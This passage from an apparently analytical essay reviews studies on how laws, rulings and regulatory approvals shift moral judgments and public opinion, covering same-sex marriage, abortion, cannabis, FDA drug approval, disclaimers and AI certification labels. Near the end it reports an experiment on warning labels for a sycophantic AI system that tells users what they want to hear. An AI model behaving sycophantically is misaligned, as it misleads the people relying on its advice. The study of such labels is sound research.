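Volokh conjectured that people will be guided by the law more where they trust the legal system. Kara-Yakoubian's third experiment tested this fairly directly. The researchers told some of the 254 participants that the laws came from a democratically elected government and others that they came from a totalitarian one in which citizens had no say. Illegal acts still seemed more wrong than legal ones under both governments. A totalitarian law ought to be weak evidence of what is right or what other people think, since its makers may not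 be trying to get things right and needn't follow public opinion.

*Law and moral order* (2018) reports a similar result without using invented countries. In its four studies, people judged ethically questionable conduct after learning how the legal case had ended. The outcome influenced their judgments whether or not they regarded the legal system as legitimate. Lane and colleagues also found broadly the same jumps at legal limits in China, which they describe as having a relatively weak rule of law.

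Trust could still matter in ways these studies would miss. Even a bad government forbids theft and murder, so participants may have assumed that what a totalitarian government bans is usually harmful, and reasonably treated the ban as evidence of harm. The effect could also exist under both governments but be smaller under one, and a sample of 254 could easily miss a modest difference. Still, the results, though limited, count against the idea that people first judge how reliable the approver is and then decide how much to believe.

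Respect for authority is a better explanation. In three of Kara-Yakoubian's four experiments, the label made more difference to participants who regarded respect for authority as a moral virtue. These people can disapprove of lawbreaking under any government, without having a view on whether the law is wise. If respect for authority drives the effect, official approval should influence them more than it influences other people.

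Nadler describes experiments in which the law's reputation did have an effect, but on people's behavior. In one, participants read about a man who passively watched his friend commit a violent crime. Most wanted him punished. Those who learned that he went unpunished were more likely to disregard the judge's instructions when they later served as mock jurors in an unrelated trial. In another, people who strongly supported abortion rights were more likely to steal a borrowed pen after reading about a legal outcome that went against their views. So one decision that people consider outrageous may make them somewhat less likely to obey the law on unrelated matters, even if calling an act illegal still makes it look worse.

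### Local opinion against the law

In the fourth experiment, with 321 Canadian residents, Kara-Yakoubian's team also varied local opinion. Some participants read that residents of the invented country considered the behavior acceptable, others that residents considered it unacceptable, and others read nothing about residents' views. Participants followed local opinion, but legal status also influenced them. Legal status had the largest effect when it agreed with local opinion and no significant effect when the two conflicted.

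If the law mattered only as a sign of what people think, it should have had no further effect once participants knew what people thought. But it added most when it agreed with the opinion they had just read about. This fits a simpler account, in which people weigh several cues together and opposing cues cancel out. The conflict result calls for caution, though, because everyone who read about local opinion rated some acts where it matched the law and some where it didn't, and the summary doesn't specify which ratings the researchers compared.

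This also lends some indirect support to Volokh's conjecture that law has most influence where views are weak or unsettled. The support is indirect because his conjecture is about the strength of a person's own opinion, while the experiment varied the opinion of strangers. A closer test would compare the effect of legality on acts participants already feel strongly about, such as using a racial slur, with its effect on acts they feel less strongly about, such as leaving a shopping cart in a parking lot.

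### Permission

Most of this research is about prohibition rather than official approval. In Kara-Yakoubian's experiments, acts were labelled either "illegal" or "not illegal", and an act can be "not illegal" without any official having judged it. Because every participant got one label or the other, we can't tell how much of the difference came from "illegal" making acts look worse and how much from "not illegal" making them look better. The second amount is the one that matters for approvals, and it could be zero.

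In *Law and moral order*, participants who learned that a case had ended in exoneration, or that the authorities had closed it without charges, judged the conduct more permissible than participants who learned of an indictment or a conviction. Two of the four studies also included people who received no legal information. Compared with their judgments, the effect of each outcome depended on the issue, so learning of a favorable outcome doesn't reliably make conduct seem more permissible than having no legal information.

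The studies found no difference between a closed case and an exoneration in their effect on moral judgment. Prosecutors drop cases for many reasons, including weak evidence and lack of time, whereas a court that exonerates someone has decided in his favor. People seem to have treated the end of official interest as clearance. A company might benefit in the same way when an investigation of its product lapses, even though no official has vouched for the product.

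In *The influence of the legislative and judicial branches on moral judgment* (2022), participants rated ethically dubious acts that either a legislature or a court had permitted or prohibited. They judged an act to be more moral when it was legally permitted than when it was prohibited. Legislatures and courts had similar influence, which fits poorly with the idea that people defer mainly to officials they have elected. When the two branches disagreed, both had less influence. If that holds for regulators, an approval in one country will persuade fewer people once a regulator elsewhere has refused the same product.

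The authors also conclude that the law worked by changing perceived norms. Participants who learned that an act was permitted thought it more socially acceptable, and this accounted for their milder moral judgment. That supports the group channel, but the same participants rated both the morality of the acts and their social acceptability, so it is hard to tell which judgment influenced the other. People who decide that something is fine will often assume that others think so too.

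Chen and Yeh (2025), in *Shaping societal norms*, hired data-entry workers to transcribe news reports of American court decisions about obscenity, instead of asking people to react to a label. They randomly assigned each worker reports of either progressive or conservative decisions. Workers who transcribed progressive decisions came to hold more liberal sexual attitudes, and their perceptions of the norm also shifted, but their own reported behavior did not. Because the job wasn't obviously a test of their opinions, the workers had less reason to guess at a desired answer. But a news report usually includes some account of the dispute and the court's reasons, so the workers may have responded to the arguments, as Krauthammer hoped voters would in a debate about guns, rather than to the fact that a court had ruled.

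### Whether people stop checking

An approval could also matter because people who hear of it stop looking into the question themselves. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legal rule works as an "exclusionary reason", a reason not to weigh the other reasons again because the authority has already done so. Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025) tested this idea in *Norms as obligations*, using an experiment with 784 American online workers.

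Each worker chose between an option that paid her six tokens and one that paid her five, at ten cents a token. Her choice also decided whether a stranger received one token or five. The six-token option gave the stranger five tokens half the time and one token the other half. She could find out which before choosing, for free in one version and for a cent in the other. Workers in two of the three groups saw a written request on the screen to take a particular option, with a reminder that they were free not to.

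Without a request, 32 percent of workers looked up what the stranger would get. When there was a request, 25 percent did, and it made no difference whether the request favored the worker's own earnings or cost her a token. Among workers who hadn't looked, a request to take the five-token option cut the share who took the six-token option by 51 percentage points. Some workers who had looked, and knew that the six-token option was better for both people, still followed the request.

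The drop from 32 to 25 percent is modest and only just statistically significant. The researchers did not preregister their hypotheses, which they attribute to the field's practice in 2017, when they ran the experiment. The comparison between the two kinds of request had a statistical power of 0.52, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The authority was also an experimenter telling people what to do, whereas a regulator that approves hospital software only permits hospitals to buy it and leaves them to decide whether they should.

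Still, approval could plausibly affect busy buyers in this way. If a hospital stops asking for a product's error rates once the product is certified, its staff may not believe anything new about the software, but they lose a chance to find out that it performs badly. Any good opinion they already have of it may then last longer than it should. Most workers in the experiment didn't look even without a request, which suggests that approval is often not what stops people from checking.

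### From the approved act to the next one

The British students in Lane and colleagues' experiment took about ten minutes to finish, and the workers in Hoeft and colleagues' experiment took about seven, so we can't tell from these sessions whether the effect lasts. An effect that fades within hours won't help to pass a second law some years later. There is slightly better evidence that effects last from games in which experimenters impose a rule, such as a minimum contribution to a common fund. Lane and colleagues cite studies in which such rules went on affecting behavior after the experimenters withdrew them, though laboratory games are very different from legislatures.

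A larger gap is that participants mostly judge the same act whose legal status they have just learned, so their answers show attitudes to step A rather than to the next step. Chen and Yeh's experiment changed attitudes about sex, a wider subject than what the law allows people to publish, so their result may come closest to showing that a change in attitude can spread from one question to another.

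Bilz and Nadler use insider trading to describe a proper test of whether a law's effect on moral judgment spreads to conduct the law doesn't cover. American federal law doesn't forbid trading by someone who happens to overhear a company's secret. If a ban on other insider trading also made people think worse of someone who trades on an overheard secret, they argue, it would have changed the perceived morality of the practice. If the ban only made people who overhear secrets trade less, that might be because they don't know exactly what it covers or fear that the police will arrest them by mistake.

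The evidence from legal limits could support either side of the slippery-slope argument. A limit makes an act just beyond it look much worse than one just inside it, so people who know that supervised cars are legal and unsupervised ones are not may distinguish between them more firmly. However, Lane and colleagues suggest that limits may also shift judgments along the rest of the scale. Many drivers think 74 mph is acceptable where the limit is 70, but might not if the limit were 65. By the same reasoning, raising the limit would make even higher speeds look acceptable, including some that remain illegal. Lane and colleagues use the speeding example to show a limitation of their method, which compared judgments around limits that did not change.

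## What happens to opinion when real laws change

Participants in laboratory experiments judge an act minutes after learning whether it is legal. Outside the laboratory, people hear about a new law from the news and each other, usually when they already have views on the subject, and often after opinion has been shifting for years. The Society Pages, a sociology site, cites Pew Research Center surveys in which 34 percent of Americans favored letting gay and lesbian couples marry in 2003 and 49 percent did in 2013. Most states still didn't allow such marriages in 2013, so legalization can't explain most of that rise. When support is higher after a law passes than before, rising support may have led to the law.

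### Separating a law's effect from its causes

Researchers have two main ways around this problem. One is to compare places that adopt the same law at different times. In January 2009, two American states allowed same-sex marriage. By January 2015, 35 states and the District of Columbia did, according to *Marriage Equality's Lessons* (Eskridge, 2021).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for same-sex marriage rises from 40 to 48 percent in states that legalize it, and from 36 to 41 percent over the same years in states that don't. The law's estimated effect is the eight-point rise minus the five-point rise, or three points. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the right answer only if support would have risen equally in both groups without the law. This is a strong assumption, because courts and legislatures may act first where opinion is changing fastest. In that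 case, part of the three-point difference would come from the trend that led to the law, not from the law itself.

The other way to measure a decision's effect on opinion is to survey people shortly before and after it. Support for same-sex marriage rose by about 1.5 points a year in Pew's surveys, so the long-term trend adds almost nothing over a few weeks. But the whole country hears about a Supreme Court ruling at once, so there is no comparison group, and the surveys can't separate the ruling's effect from that of the celebrations or protests it sets off. A few weeks may also be too short for people to change their minds.

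### Same-sex marriage in the United States

Iowa's Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage in 2009 with a unanimous ruling that many Iowans disliked. *Does Policy Adoption Change Opinions on Minority Rights?* (Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert, 2014) used a telephone survey that interviewed the same people just before and just after the ruling. The people most likely to change their answers had opposed same-sex marriage even though their demographic characteristics predicted support. The researchers think the ruling signaled a new social norm, which pressured some respondents to modify the attitudes they expressed. Those respondents may have changed their minds, or only what they were willing to tell an interviewer.

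Flores and Barclay (2016), in *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, compared four theories of how a new policy affects opinion. People may turn against it (backlash), the policy may win them over (legitimacy), supporters and opponents may move further apart (polarization), or the policy may reflect an agreement that already exists (consensus). They used surveys of the same people around 2013, when the US Supreme Court decided two marriage cases and some states introduced same-sex marriage. Anti-gay attitudes fell most among residents of those states, and the surveys showed little sign of backlash or polarization.

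They concluded that legitimacy and consensus fit best, but only legitimacy involves a law changing people's minds, so the result supports the slippery-slope argument less than it may seem to. The Williams Institute's *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016), a summary of the same research, also describes the effect cautiously, as greater approval of the minority group "or at least less opposition" to it.

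*Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues, 2019) used far more data, about a million responses collected over 12 years from visitors to Project Implicit, a website where people can test their own biases. Explicit bias is what people report when asked directly. Implicit bias is measured with a timed sorting task, and people count as biased if they pair gay people with bad words faster than with good words.

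Before legalization, implicit and explicit antigay bias were stable or falling. After a state legalized same-sex marriage, bias there fell at roughly double the earlier rate. In the 15 states that had not legalized it themselves, bias rose immediately after the Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling in Obergefell v. Hodges legalized it nationwide. Eric Hehman, the senior researcher, suggested that support in those states was still too low for a majority to accept a federal ruling.

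People choose to visit Project Implicit, so its visitors don't represent the population, and a marriage ruling in the news might attract a different mix of them. The team also used 10,870 respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and Inverse quotes their summary that five measures consistently supported the link. This makes it less likely that a quirk of the website explains the result, but it doesn't show whether the laws changed attitudes or attitudes changed the laws. Hehman said in McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* (2019) that his team had some evidence that the laws caused the change, but that "it is possible the effect goes in both directions." Bias had been declining slowly, and it still declined fairly slowly at twice the rate, so the result needn't mean that many people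 changed sides.

Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, studied how the 2015 ruling affected people's own support for same-sex marriage and their perception of other Americans' support. In a controlled experiment, participants who learned that a favorable ruling was likely became more supportive and thought other Americans were more supportive too. The researchers then surveyed 1,063 people five times between March and late July 2015, ending four weeks after the ruling. Perceived support among other Americans rose sharply, but people's own attitudes didn't change. A separate data set, in which different people answered before and after the ruling, showed the same pattern.

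The size of the change in perceived norms is unclear. According to the researchers' article in Behavioral Scientist, *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, it was twice the increase in personal support over the previous 15 years. Pew recorded a 15-point increase in only ten of those years, so if the comparison is literal, perceived support would have jumped by 30 points or more within weeks. That is hard to believe, and the comparison may be with a yearly rate or use a different scale. It seems safer to rely on the direction of the change, which was the same for liberals and conservatives.

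Tankard and Paluck found no change in personal attitudes, while Ofosu and colleagues found changes in both directions, but these results may be compatible. The ruling changed the law in only 15 states, so most of Tankard and Paluck's participants probably lived where same-sex marriage was already legal. A rise in bias in some states could also disappear in a national average, and attitudes that shift over several years might not change measurably in four weeks.

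### Rulings on abortion

An average can hide polarization as well as regional differences. If half the population becomes ten points more favorable to a measure and the other half ten points less favorable, average support stays the same even though the public is more divided.

Franklin and Kosaki (1989), in *Republican Schoolmaster*, studied opinion after Roe v. Wade, the 1973 ruling that established a constitutional right to abortion in the United States. They found that support rose for abortions that protect a woman's health, but people became more polarized over "discretionary" abortions, the ones sought for other reasons.

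Franklin and Kosaki compared people who knew about the ruling with people who didn't. This is a weak method because people who follow the news differ from those who don't in many other ways. Hanley, Salamone and Wright (2012), in *Reviving the Schoolmaster*, re-examined opinion after Roe, using a potential-outcomes framework to estimate what the same people would have thought without the ruling. They argue that the Court persuaded people more broadly than the polarization account implies, which makes Roe a less secure example of polarization.

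In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned Roe in Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization. A draft of the decision leaked on May 2, which gave researchers an event to study that hardly anyone had anticipated. Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, had surveyed people in April, and did so again after the leak and just after the ruling on June 24. They interviewed some people repeatedly, to avoid mistaking a change of respondents for a change of opinion. They also interviewed new people each time, because someone who answers the same questions three times may guess what the researchers are looking for.

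People's own views on abortion barely changed after the ruling. Support for legal access rose by 2.6 percentage points in the new samples but did not change significantly among people interviewed repeatedly. Perceived norms moved in the opposite direction from the ruling, as respondents' estimates of other Americans' support for legal abortion rose by 2.4 points in the repeated group and 2.0 points in the new samples.

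This suggests that people judge what others think more from the public reaction to a ruling than from the ruling itself. After Obergefell, the Court and the celebrations pointed the same way, so nobody could separate their influences. After Dobbs, the Court went one way while protests and news coverage went the other. Clark and colleagues counted about four million Twitter posts from around the time of the ruling that engaged with polls showing majority support for legal abortion. They couldn't show that reading such posts changed anybody's perceptions, because people who learned of the leak from social media already differed from those who didn't. Still, if public reaction is what shifts perceived norms, an approval that hardly anyone celebrates or protests, like that of most software, should shift them very little.

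The largest changes were in opinions about the Court. Between April and late June, its legitimacy fell by 11.3 points among Democrats in the repeated group and rose by 7.8 points among Republicans. Bayes' rule predicts something similar, since someone who remains nearly certain that an approved product is dangerous should trust the regulator less. An approval can therefore make the next one less persuasive to people who disagreed with the first.

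However, the ruling seemed to influence beliefs about some narrower questions. After the leak, the share of respondents who thought the Court should overturn Roe rose by 3.0 points in the repeated group and by 6.4 points in the new samples, mainly because more Republicans supported overturning it. The law at issue in Dobbs banned most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy. When Clark and colleagues asked when a fetus becomes "viable, that is, a human life", the average answer fell from just above 15 weeks before the ruling to just below it afterward.

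Doctors usually put viability, the ability to survive outside the womb, at about 24 weeks, and the ban was legally controversial because it applied well before then. Some people may therefore have mistaken the legal limit for a medical fact. The question was confusingly worded, and the researchers first asked it after the leak, so there are no earlier answers for comparison. But the result is what Volokh would expect, since more people have firm views about abortion than about when a fetus becomes viable.

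Attitudes may also change later, as people experience a law's consequences. A 2026 Columbia Gorge News article by the team behind the book *Not Going Back* described a "significant, sustained and politically consequential" shift in American opinion on abortion in the four years since Dobbs. By then state bans had taken effect and people had seen what they did, so the shift is poor evidence about the influence of the ruling itself. But it does show that a survey taken three days after a decision can miss most of the eventual change in opinion.

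### The public as a thermostat

Political scientists also have a model in which public demand for a policy falls as the government supplies more of it. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when the room is warm enough. In its simplest form, the model is:

R = P* − P

P is how much of a policy the government provides, P* is how much the public would like, and R is how much more the public wants. Suppose a program gets $80 billion and the public would like it to get $100 billion, so R is $20 billion. If the legislature raises spending to $95 billion, R falls to $5 billion, and fewer people will tell pollsters that the government should spend more, even though nobody has changed their mind about how much the program ought to get.

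In this model, an approval that persuades people raises P*. If the extra $15 billion also convinced people that the program deserved $110 billion, R would be 15, down from the original 20. People can therefore come to like a policy more while their demand for further increases falls. Demand grows only if P* rises by more than P does. Poll questions about whether the government should do more or less measure R, so they can't show by themselves whether a new policy persuaded anyone.

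Wlezien tested the model with an annual American survey that asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount in various areas. He measured net support for more spending by subtracting the percentage who answered "too much" from the percentage who answered "too little." Between 1977 and 1991, a 1 percent increase in defense appropriations, adjusted for inflation, was associated with a 2.7-point drop in net support for more defense spending. He had only 15 years of data, but the result was similar without 1981 and 1982, the years when appropriations increased most.

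For social programs the response was much weaker, at 0.18 points for each 1 percent increase in their total funding. Except for welfare, people didn't reliably respond to the funding of the program they were asked about. Wlezien attributes this to people hearing much less about the budgets of individual social programs than about defense. Most approvals of AI products also get little coverage, so the public may react to a general impression of how much AI the government is allowing rather than to any particular decision.

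Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, extended the work on social programs to 1976–2019. They studied education, the environment, health and welfare, and found that people mainly responded to total spending on all four. Net support for more spending was about three points lower under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones, even at the same level of spending, which suggests that some people infer what the government is doing from who runs it.

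Over those decades the amount of social spending people wanted seems to have risen a great deal, but it rose with the size of the economy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for P* because surveys almost never ask people how much spending they want in total. More spending may still have made people want somewhat more of it. If it did, the effect was too small to outweigh the thermostat.

In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner think the thermostatic model fits issues that divide the political parties, but they expect opinion to follow a long-term trend on issues where society's values are changing. Same-sex marriage followed such a trend, and once a state allows it, policy can't go much further. AI autonomy can be permitted to different degrees, like spending in a budget, so a thermostatic response is at least possible.

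### Cannabis after legalization

Canada legalized recreational cannabis in 2018. *Changes in cannabis attitudes and perceptions* (2026) covers the next five years in a group of Canadian adults. According to *Canada*, a short summary of the paper by DB Recovery Resources, recreational use became more socially acceptable, especially among people who hadn't used cannabis before legalization. But participants also came to see regular use as riskier and more addictive, and they saw fewer health benefits in cannabis. Medical use became less acceptable.

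After legalization, Canadians accepted recreational cannabis use more but also thought cannabis more dangerous, which suggests they didn't take legalization as a verdict that it was safe. People can evidently decide that others should be free to do something without deciding that it's safe. The study had no comparison group of people living where cannabis remained illegal, so the package warnings that came with legalization, or anything else that happened in those years, may have contributed to these changes.

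NORML's *Study* (2020), a news item from a group that campaigns for legal cannabis, describes research on 338 students at two universities, one in Washington, which had legalized recreational use, and one in Wisconsin, which hadn't. Attitudes did not change significantly more in Washington than in Wisconsin, but with so few students, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Which conditions favor acceptance, no change or backlash

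Acceptance seems most likely among people who were already close to it. This was the pattern in Iowa, and *Effects of Same-Sex Legislation on Attitudes toward Homosexuality* reports a similar one in World Values Survey data from 1989 to 2014. In that data, laws recognizing same-sex couples were associated with more favorable attitudes only among people who were already generally supportive of homosexuality. Such laws might still decide a close vote by turning mild supporters into firm ones, but they would do little to win over opponents. The American results also suggest that acceptance is more likely when people's own state makes the decision.

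Personal attitudes most often stay the same in the weeks after a ruling, at least on subjects like marriage and abortion, where most adults already have an opinion. Perceived norms can change much faster. Someone who still dislikes a measure but now thinks most people support it may stop arguing against it, which would make a further measure easier to pass even though her own opinion hasn't changed. Surveys lasting a few weeks can't show whether she later comes to agree with the majority.

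Backlash seems rarer than news coverage might suggest. In a study described in UCI News' *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash*, researchers surveyed more than 2,400 people about same-sex marriage in early June 2013, shortly before that month's Supreme Court rulings. They found no backlash in public opinion. People who already opposed a decision can organize protests, lawsuits and ballot campaigns against it without any change in average opinion.

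The clearest evidence for backlash in opinion comes from the 15 states that had not adopted same-sex marriage when the US Supreme Court imposed it. This suggests that backlash is more likely when an outside authority overrides a local majority. But being overridden can't be the only cause, because Turnbull-Dugarte reports in a working paper that there was also a backlash in Israel after the ruling, which did not change Israeli law.

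## What people take a safety approval or certificate to mean

Laws on marriage and cannabis settle what people may do, but a regulator that approves a drug or a steering system also makes a factual claim about that product. Researchers can therefore compare what people think the approval means with what the regulator found. They have done this most often for US prescription drugs, which companies generally can't sell until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them.

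The FDA approves a drug for a stated use when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. An approved drug may still help only a minority of the people who take it, cause serious side effects, or work less well than an older drug.

### What patients think drug approval means

In 2011 Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin of Dartmouth published a survey and randomized trial with a national sample of 2,944 American adults. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* reports that 39 percent of them thought the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25 percent thought it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

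The FDA later ran its own survey of 1,744 adults, described in *FDA Survey Finds Americans Don't Really Understand Drug Approvals* (Brennan, 2019). More than half knew that the agency weighs benefits against risks. But only 25.1 percent knew that an approved drug may not help most of the people who use it, and 42.9 percent couldn't correctly say that approved drugs may cause harm.

| Belief | Share who held it | What the FDA does |
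|---|---|---|
| The FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs | 39% (published 2011) | Asks whether benefits outweigh risks |
| It approves only drugs without serious side effects | 25% (published 2011) | Accepts serious side effects if the benefits justify them |
| An approved drug will cure the condition | 17.5% (published 2019) | Requires a benefit, which may be small |
| It approves all over-the-counter drugs | 69.3% (published 2019) | Lets many be sold under general rules, without approving each product |
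| It approves dietary supplements | 24.9% (published 2019) | Does not approve them before sale |

The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether Americans' understanding of approval improved. People may also agree with a survey statement they had never thought about before. Interviews avoid that problem. For *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* (2026), Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues interviewed 30 American women with breast cancer. Many took approval to mean that a drug was safe and effective or that its benefits outweighed its risks, but others assumed that an approved drug "helps most people" or beats the standard treatment. Only 41 percent of the 42 breast cancer drug uses that the FDA approved over two decades have been shown to lengthen patients' lives, and the median gain was 2.8 months.

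Few of these women knew that there are different routes to FDA approval. Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts an early measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and the company has to confirm the benefit afterward. Two of the eight breast cancer uses approved this way lost their approval because the benefit was never confirmed. The researchers recruited through patient organizations, so their interviewees probably knew more about drug approval than most patients do.

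Overrating an approval doesn't by itself create a slippery slope. Someone who believes that the FDA approves only extremely effective drugs will think too well of the drugs it has approved, but she has no reason to think well of a drug it hasn't examined. She may even be less willing than other people to take one, because she thinks the FDA's test is so demanding. Someone who overrates the certificate for a supervised car might likewise insist that the unsupervised car get a certificate too. Her mistake makes step B more likely if she thinks the first certificate already covers a car driving alone, or if she thinks so highly of the regulator that she won't question its next approval.

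Schwartz and Woloshin also tested whether a brief explanation would improve people's choices. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one approved because it lowered cholesterol and the other because it reduced heart attacks. They also chose between two heartburn drugs, one newly approved and one approved eight years earlier. One group read no explanation. A second read that lower cholesterol doesn't always mean fewer heart attacks or, for the heartburn drugs, that it takes time to establish whether a new drug is safe. The explanations were 23 and 37 words long (Henry, 2011, *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*). A third group also got advice about which kind of drug to ask for.

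The explanation raised the share who chose the drug that reduced heart attacks from 59 to 71 percent, and the share who chose the older heartburn drug from 34 to 53 percent. The advice added nothing to either result. In both cases, the explanation changed the choice of about 29 percent of the people who would otherwise have made the worse one (12 points out of 41, and 19 out of 66). That is a lot for a sentence or two, but most of them still made the worse choice. The participants were also choosing between imaginary drugs moments after reading the note, with no doctor or advertisement to sway them.

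### What professionals think it means

Hospitals and other corporate buyers employ experts, but even experts can misunderstand what approval requires. In *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, a survey of 226 American pharmacists, 91 percent knew that approval typically means that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms. But 83 percent wrongly thought that the FDA requires clinically significant results, statistically significant ones, or both. Fewer than one in ten of the pharmacists who received the survey answered it, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

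Doctors also read more into official labels than they should. The FDA can designate a drug in development as a "breakthrough therapy" based on early results, which speeds up its work on the drug but isn't an approval. Petrie-Flom Center's *What Do Doctors Know About FDA Drug Approval Standards* (2016) reports a survey in which physicians chose between a drug with this designation and one with promising early results but no proven effect on survival or symptoms. The second description is essentially the definition of a breakthrough drug, yet 94 percent chose the drug with the designation.

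This is nearly a direct test of what an official label adds, because the evidence for the two drugs is the same. However, the word "breakthrough" may explain much of the physicians' preference. The same article cites a study in which consumers thought a drug was more effective when its description included "breakthrough" or "promising". We can't tell how many of the physicians would have chosen a drug that the FDA had labeled with a more neutral word.

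Some people openly cite an approval as a reason for the next decision. In 2022 the American health program Medicare was deciding whether to pay for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA had approved despite disputed evidence that it helped patients. *A review of public comments* found that about one in ten of the unique comments sent to the program discussed the FDA's decision. One person wrote that anything the FDA approves "has already been carefully considered." A retired physician who had cared for someone with dementia was "appalled" that the agency had approved the drug.

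These commenters disagreed about the FDA as well as the drug, and such disagreement is common. Feldman (2024) cites a 2022 survey in which 27 percent of respondents trusted the agency "a great deal" and 23 percent trusted it not very much or not at all. By Bayes' rule, the second group should learn much less from an approval than the first.

Regulators also contribute to the misreading, because the documents that patients and doctors see often leave out what the regulator knew. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) report in *The Drug Facts Box* that an FDA review team leader concluded that the sleeping pill Rozerem's effect was of "marginal clinical significance" and that patients didn't seem to notice any benefit, but the label didn't mention this. The label for a higher dose of the dementia drug Aricept didn't disclose that the FDA's medical and statistical reviewers had recommended against approving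 it. These assessments were in the agency's published reviews, which typically run to hundreds of pages.

*Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians* concluded that regulated information about cancer drugs in Europe risks reinforcing misconceptions by not mentioning gaps in the evidence. People who don't know about these gaps may think the regulator had a stronger justification for approval than it did.

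Schwartz and Woloshin's remedy is a one-page table of how often a drug helps and how often it harms, compared with not taking it. In their trials, most consumers understood the table and made better decisions with it. They had some stake in this, as co-founders and shareholders of a company called Informulary.

### Laws against claiming approval

American lawmakers have long expected people to mistake official registration for approval. A company that wants to sell shares to the public usually has to register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews what the company discloses but doesn't judge whether the shares are a good investment. Under the U.S. Code's *Unlawful representations* section, which dates from 1933, registration doesn't mean that the SEC has found the company's statement accurate or has "passed upon the merits of, or given approval to" the shares.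 It is illegal to tell a prospective buyer otherwise.

A parallel section of the U.S. Code covers the commission's failure to act as well as its actions. The drafters evidently thought investors might take inaction for approval, as participants in *Law and moral order* did with closed cases.

Medical devices have a similar rule. Companies can bring many devices to market, including ones that use AI, by showing the FDA that the devices are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA calls this clearance and reserves the word "approval" for a more demanding review. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* section, a company breaks the law by misbranding if it uses its compliance with the clearance procedure to create "an impression of official approval". Another section applies the same rule to companies that merely have an FDA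 registration number. Goodwin's *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), a law firm's note, describes warning letters in which the agency enforced both rules. Older FDA guidance explains that a label can create a false impression through ambiguity or silence as well as through a false statement.

These rules show that lawmakers and regulators worried about the misreading, but a survey would be stronger evidence that it occurs. The rules also restrict only what sellers say. A company may truthfully advertise its device as "FDA cleared", and a customer who doesn't know the difference between clearance and approval may still conclude that the FDA approved it. A journalist or a politician can call the device approved without breaking any rule about labels. For AI models, the public testers have to issue the disclaimers themselves, and both AISI and the American standards institute NIST attach statements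 to their work saying that it isn't an endorsement.

### Whether disclaimers work

Since the 1990s, American companies that advertise a dietary supplement's effects on the body have had to state on the label that the FDA hasn't evaluated the claim. Yet in the FDA's survey, a quarter of adults thought the agency approves supplements and another quarter didn't know. Doctors in training did better. In *Knowledge Gaps and Educational Interventions in Dietary Supplement Regulations Among Resident Physicians*, 42 of the 56 who took the initial test (75 percent) knew that supplements don't need FDA approval before sale.

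These figures show that the disclaimer hasn't removed the misunderstanding, but the misunderstanding might be much more common without it. The figures can't settle this because shops across the country sell the same labeled bottles, so there is no comparison group of Americans who never saw the disclaimer.

*Confidence in the efficacy and safety of dietary supplements*, a survey of American soldiers, suggests a more specific weakness in the disclaimer. Only 3.8 percent thought the government requires supplements to work as promised, but 30.3 percent thought it requires them to be safe. The second group was partly right, because selling an unsafe supplement is illegal, but the FDA doesn't check supplements for safety before they are sold. The disclaimer is about what the seller claims the product does, so a reader could take it seriously and still assume that an official had checked the product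 for safety. Soldiers may simply distrust advertising, though, with or without a disclaimer.

There is a controlled test of warnings about AI, but not of approvals. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment (the researchers fixed their analysis in advance) with 2,610 people. The AI system was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. One group saw no label, and each of the others saw a basic notice that it was an AI, a disclosure about its sycophancy, or a disclosure about the impact of that sycophancy.

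The basic notice made no detectable difference. The two stronger labels lowered trust in the system's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and trust in its performance by 0.11. If ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.18 means about 57 percent of people who saw the label trusted the system less than the average person who didn't. The researchers had decided beforehand that effects under 0.15 were too small to matter, and several of the effects they found were smaller than that. The labels also had little effect on how far people followed the system's advice.

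Warnings can change what people choose, as Schwartz and Woloshin's notes did by 12 and 19 percentage points. Their notes contained a fact that bore directly on the reader's choice. A warning that an AI tends to flatter people isn't enough to tell whether its latest answer is flattery, so even someone who believes the warning may not know what to do with it. If that is why the notes worked better, a notice that a test "is not an endorsement" will probably do little. A notice such as "tested only with a driver watching the road" should do more, because it gives people a reason to treat the next product differently.

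### Certificates for AI systems

Researchers have run several experiments on whether a certificate makes people trust an AI system more, with mixed results. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others chosen to match the Swiss census. Labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially where a mistake would be serious. The interviewees liked the idea of labels and thought they could ease some worries, including those about privacy and data protection, but not others.

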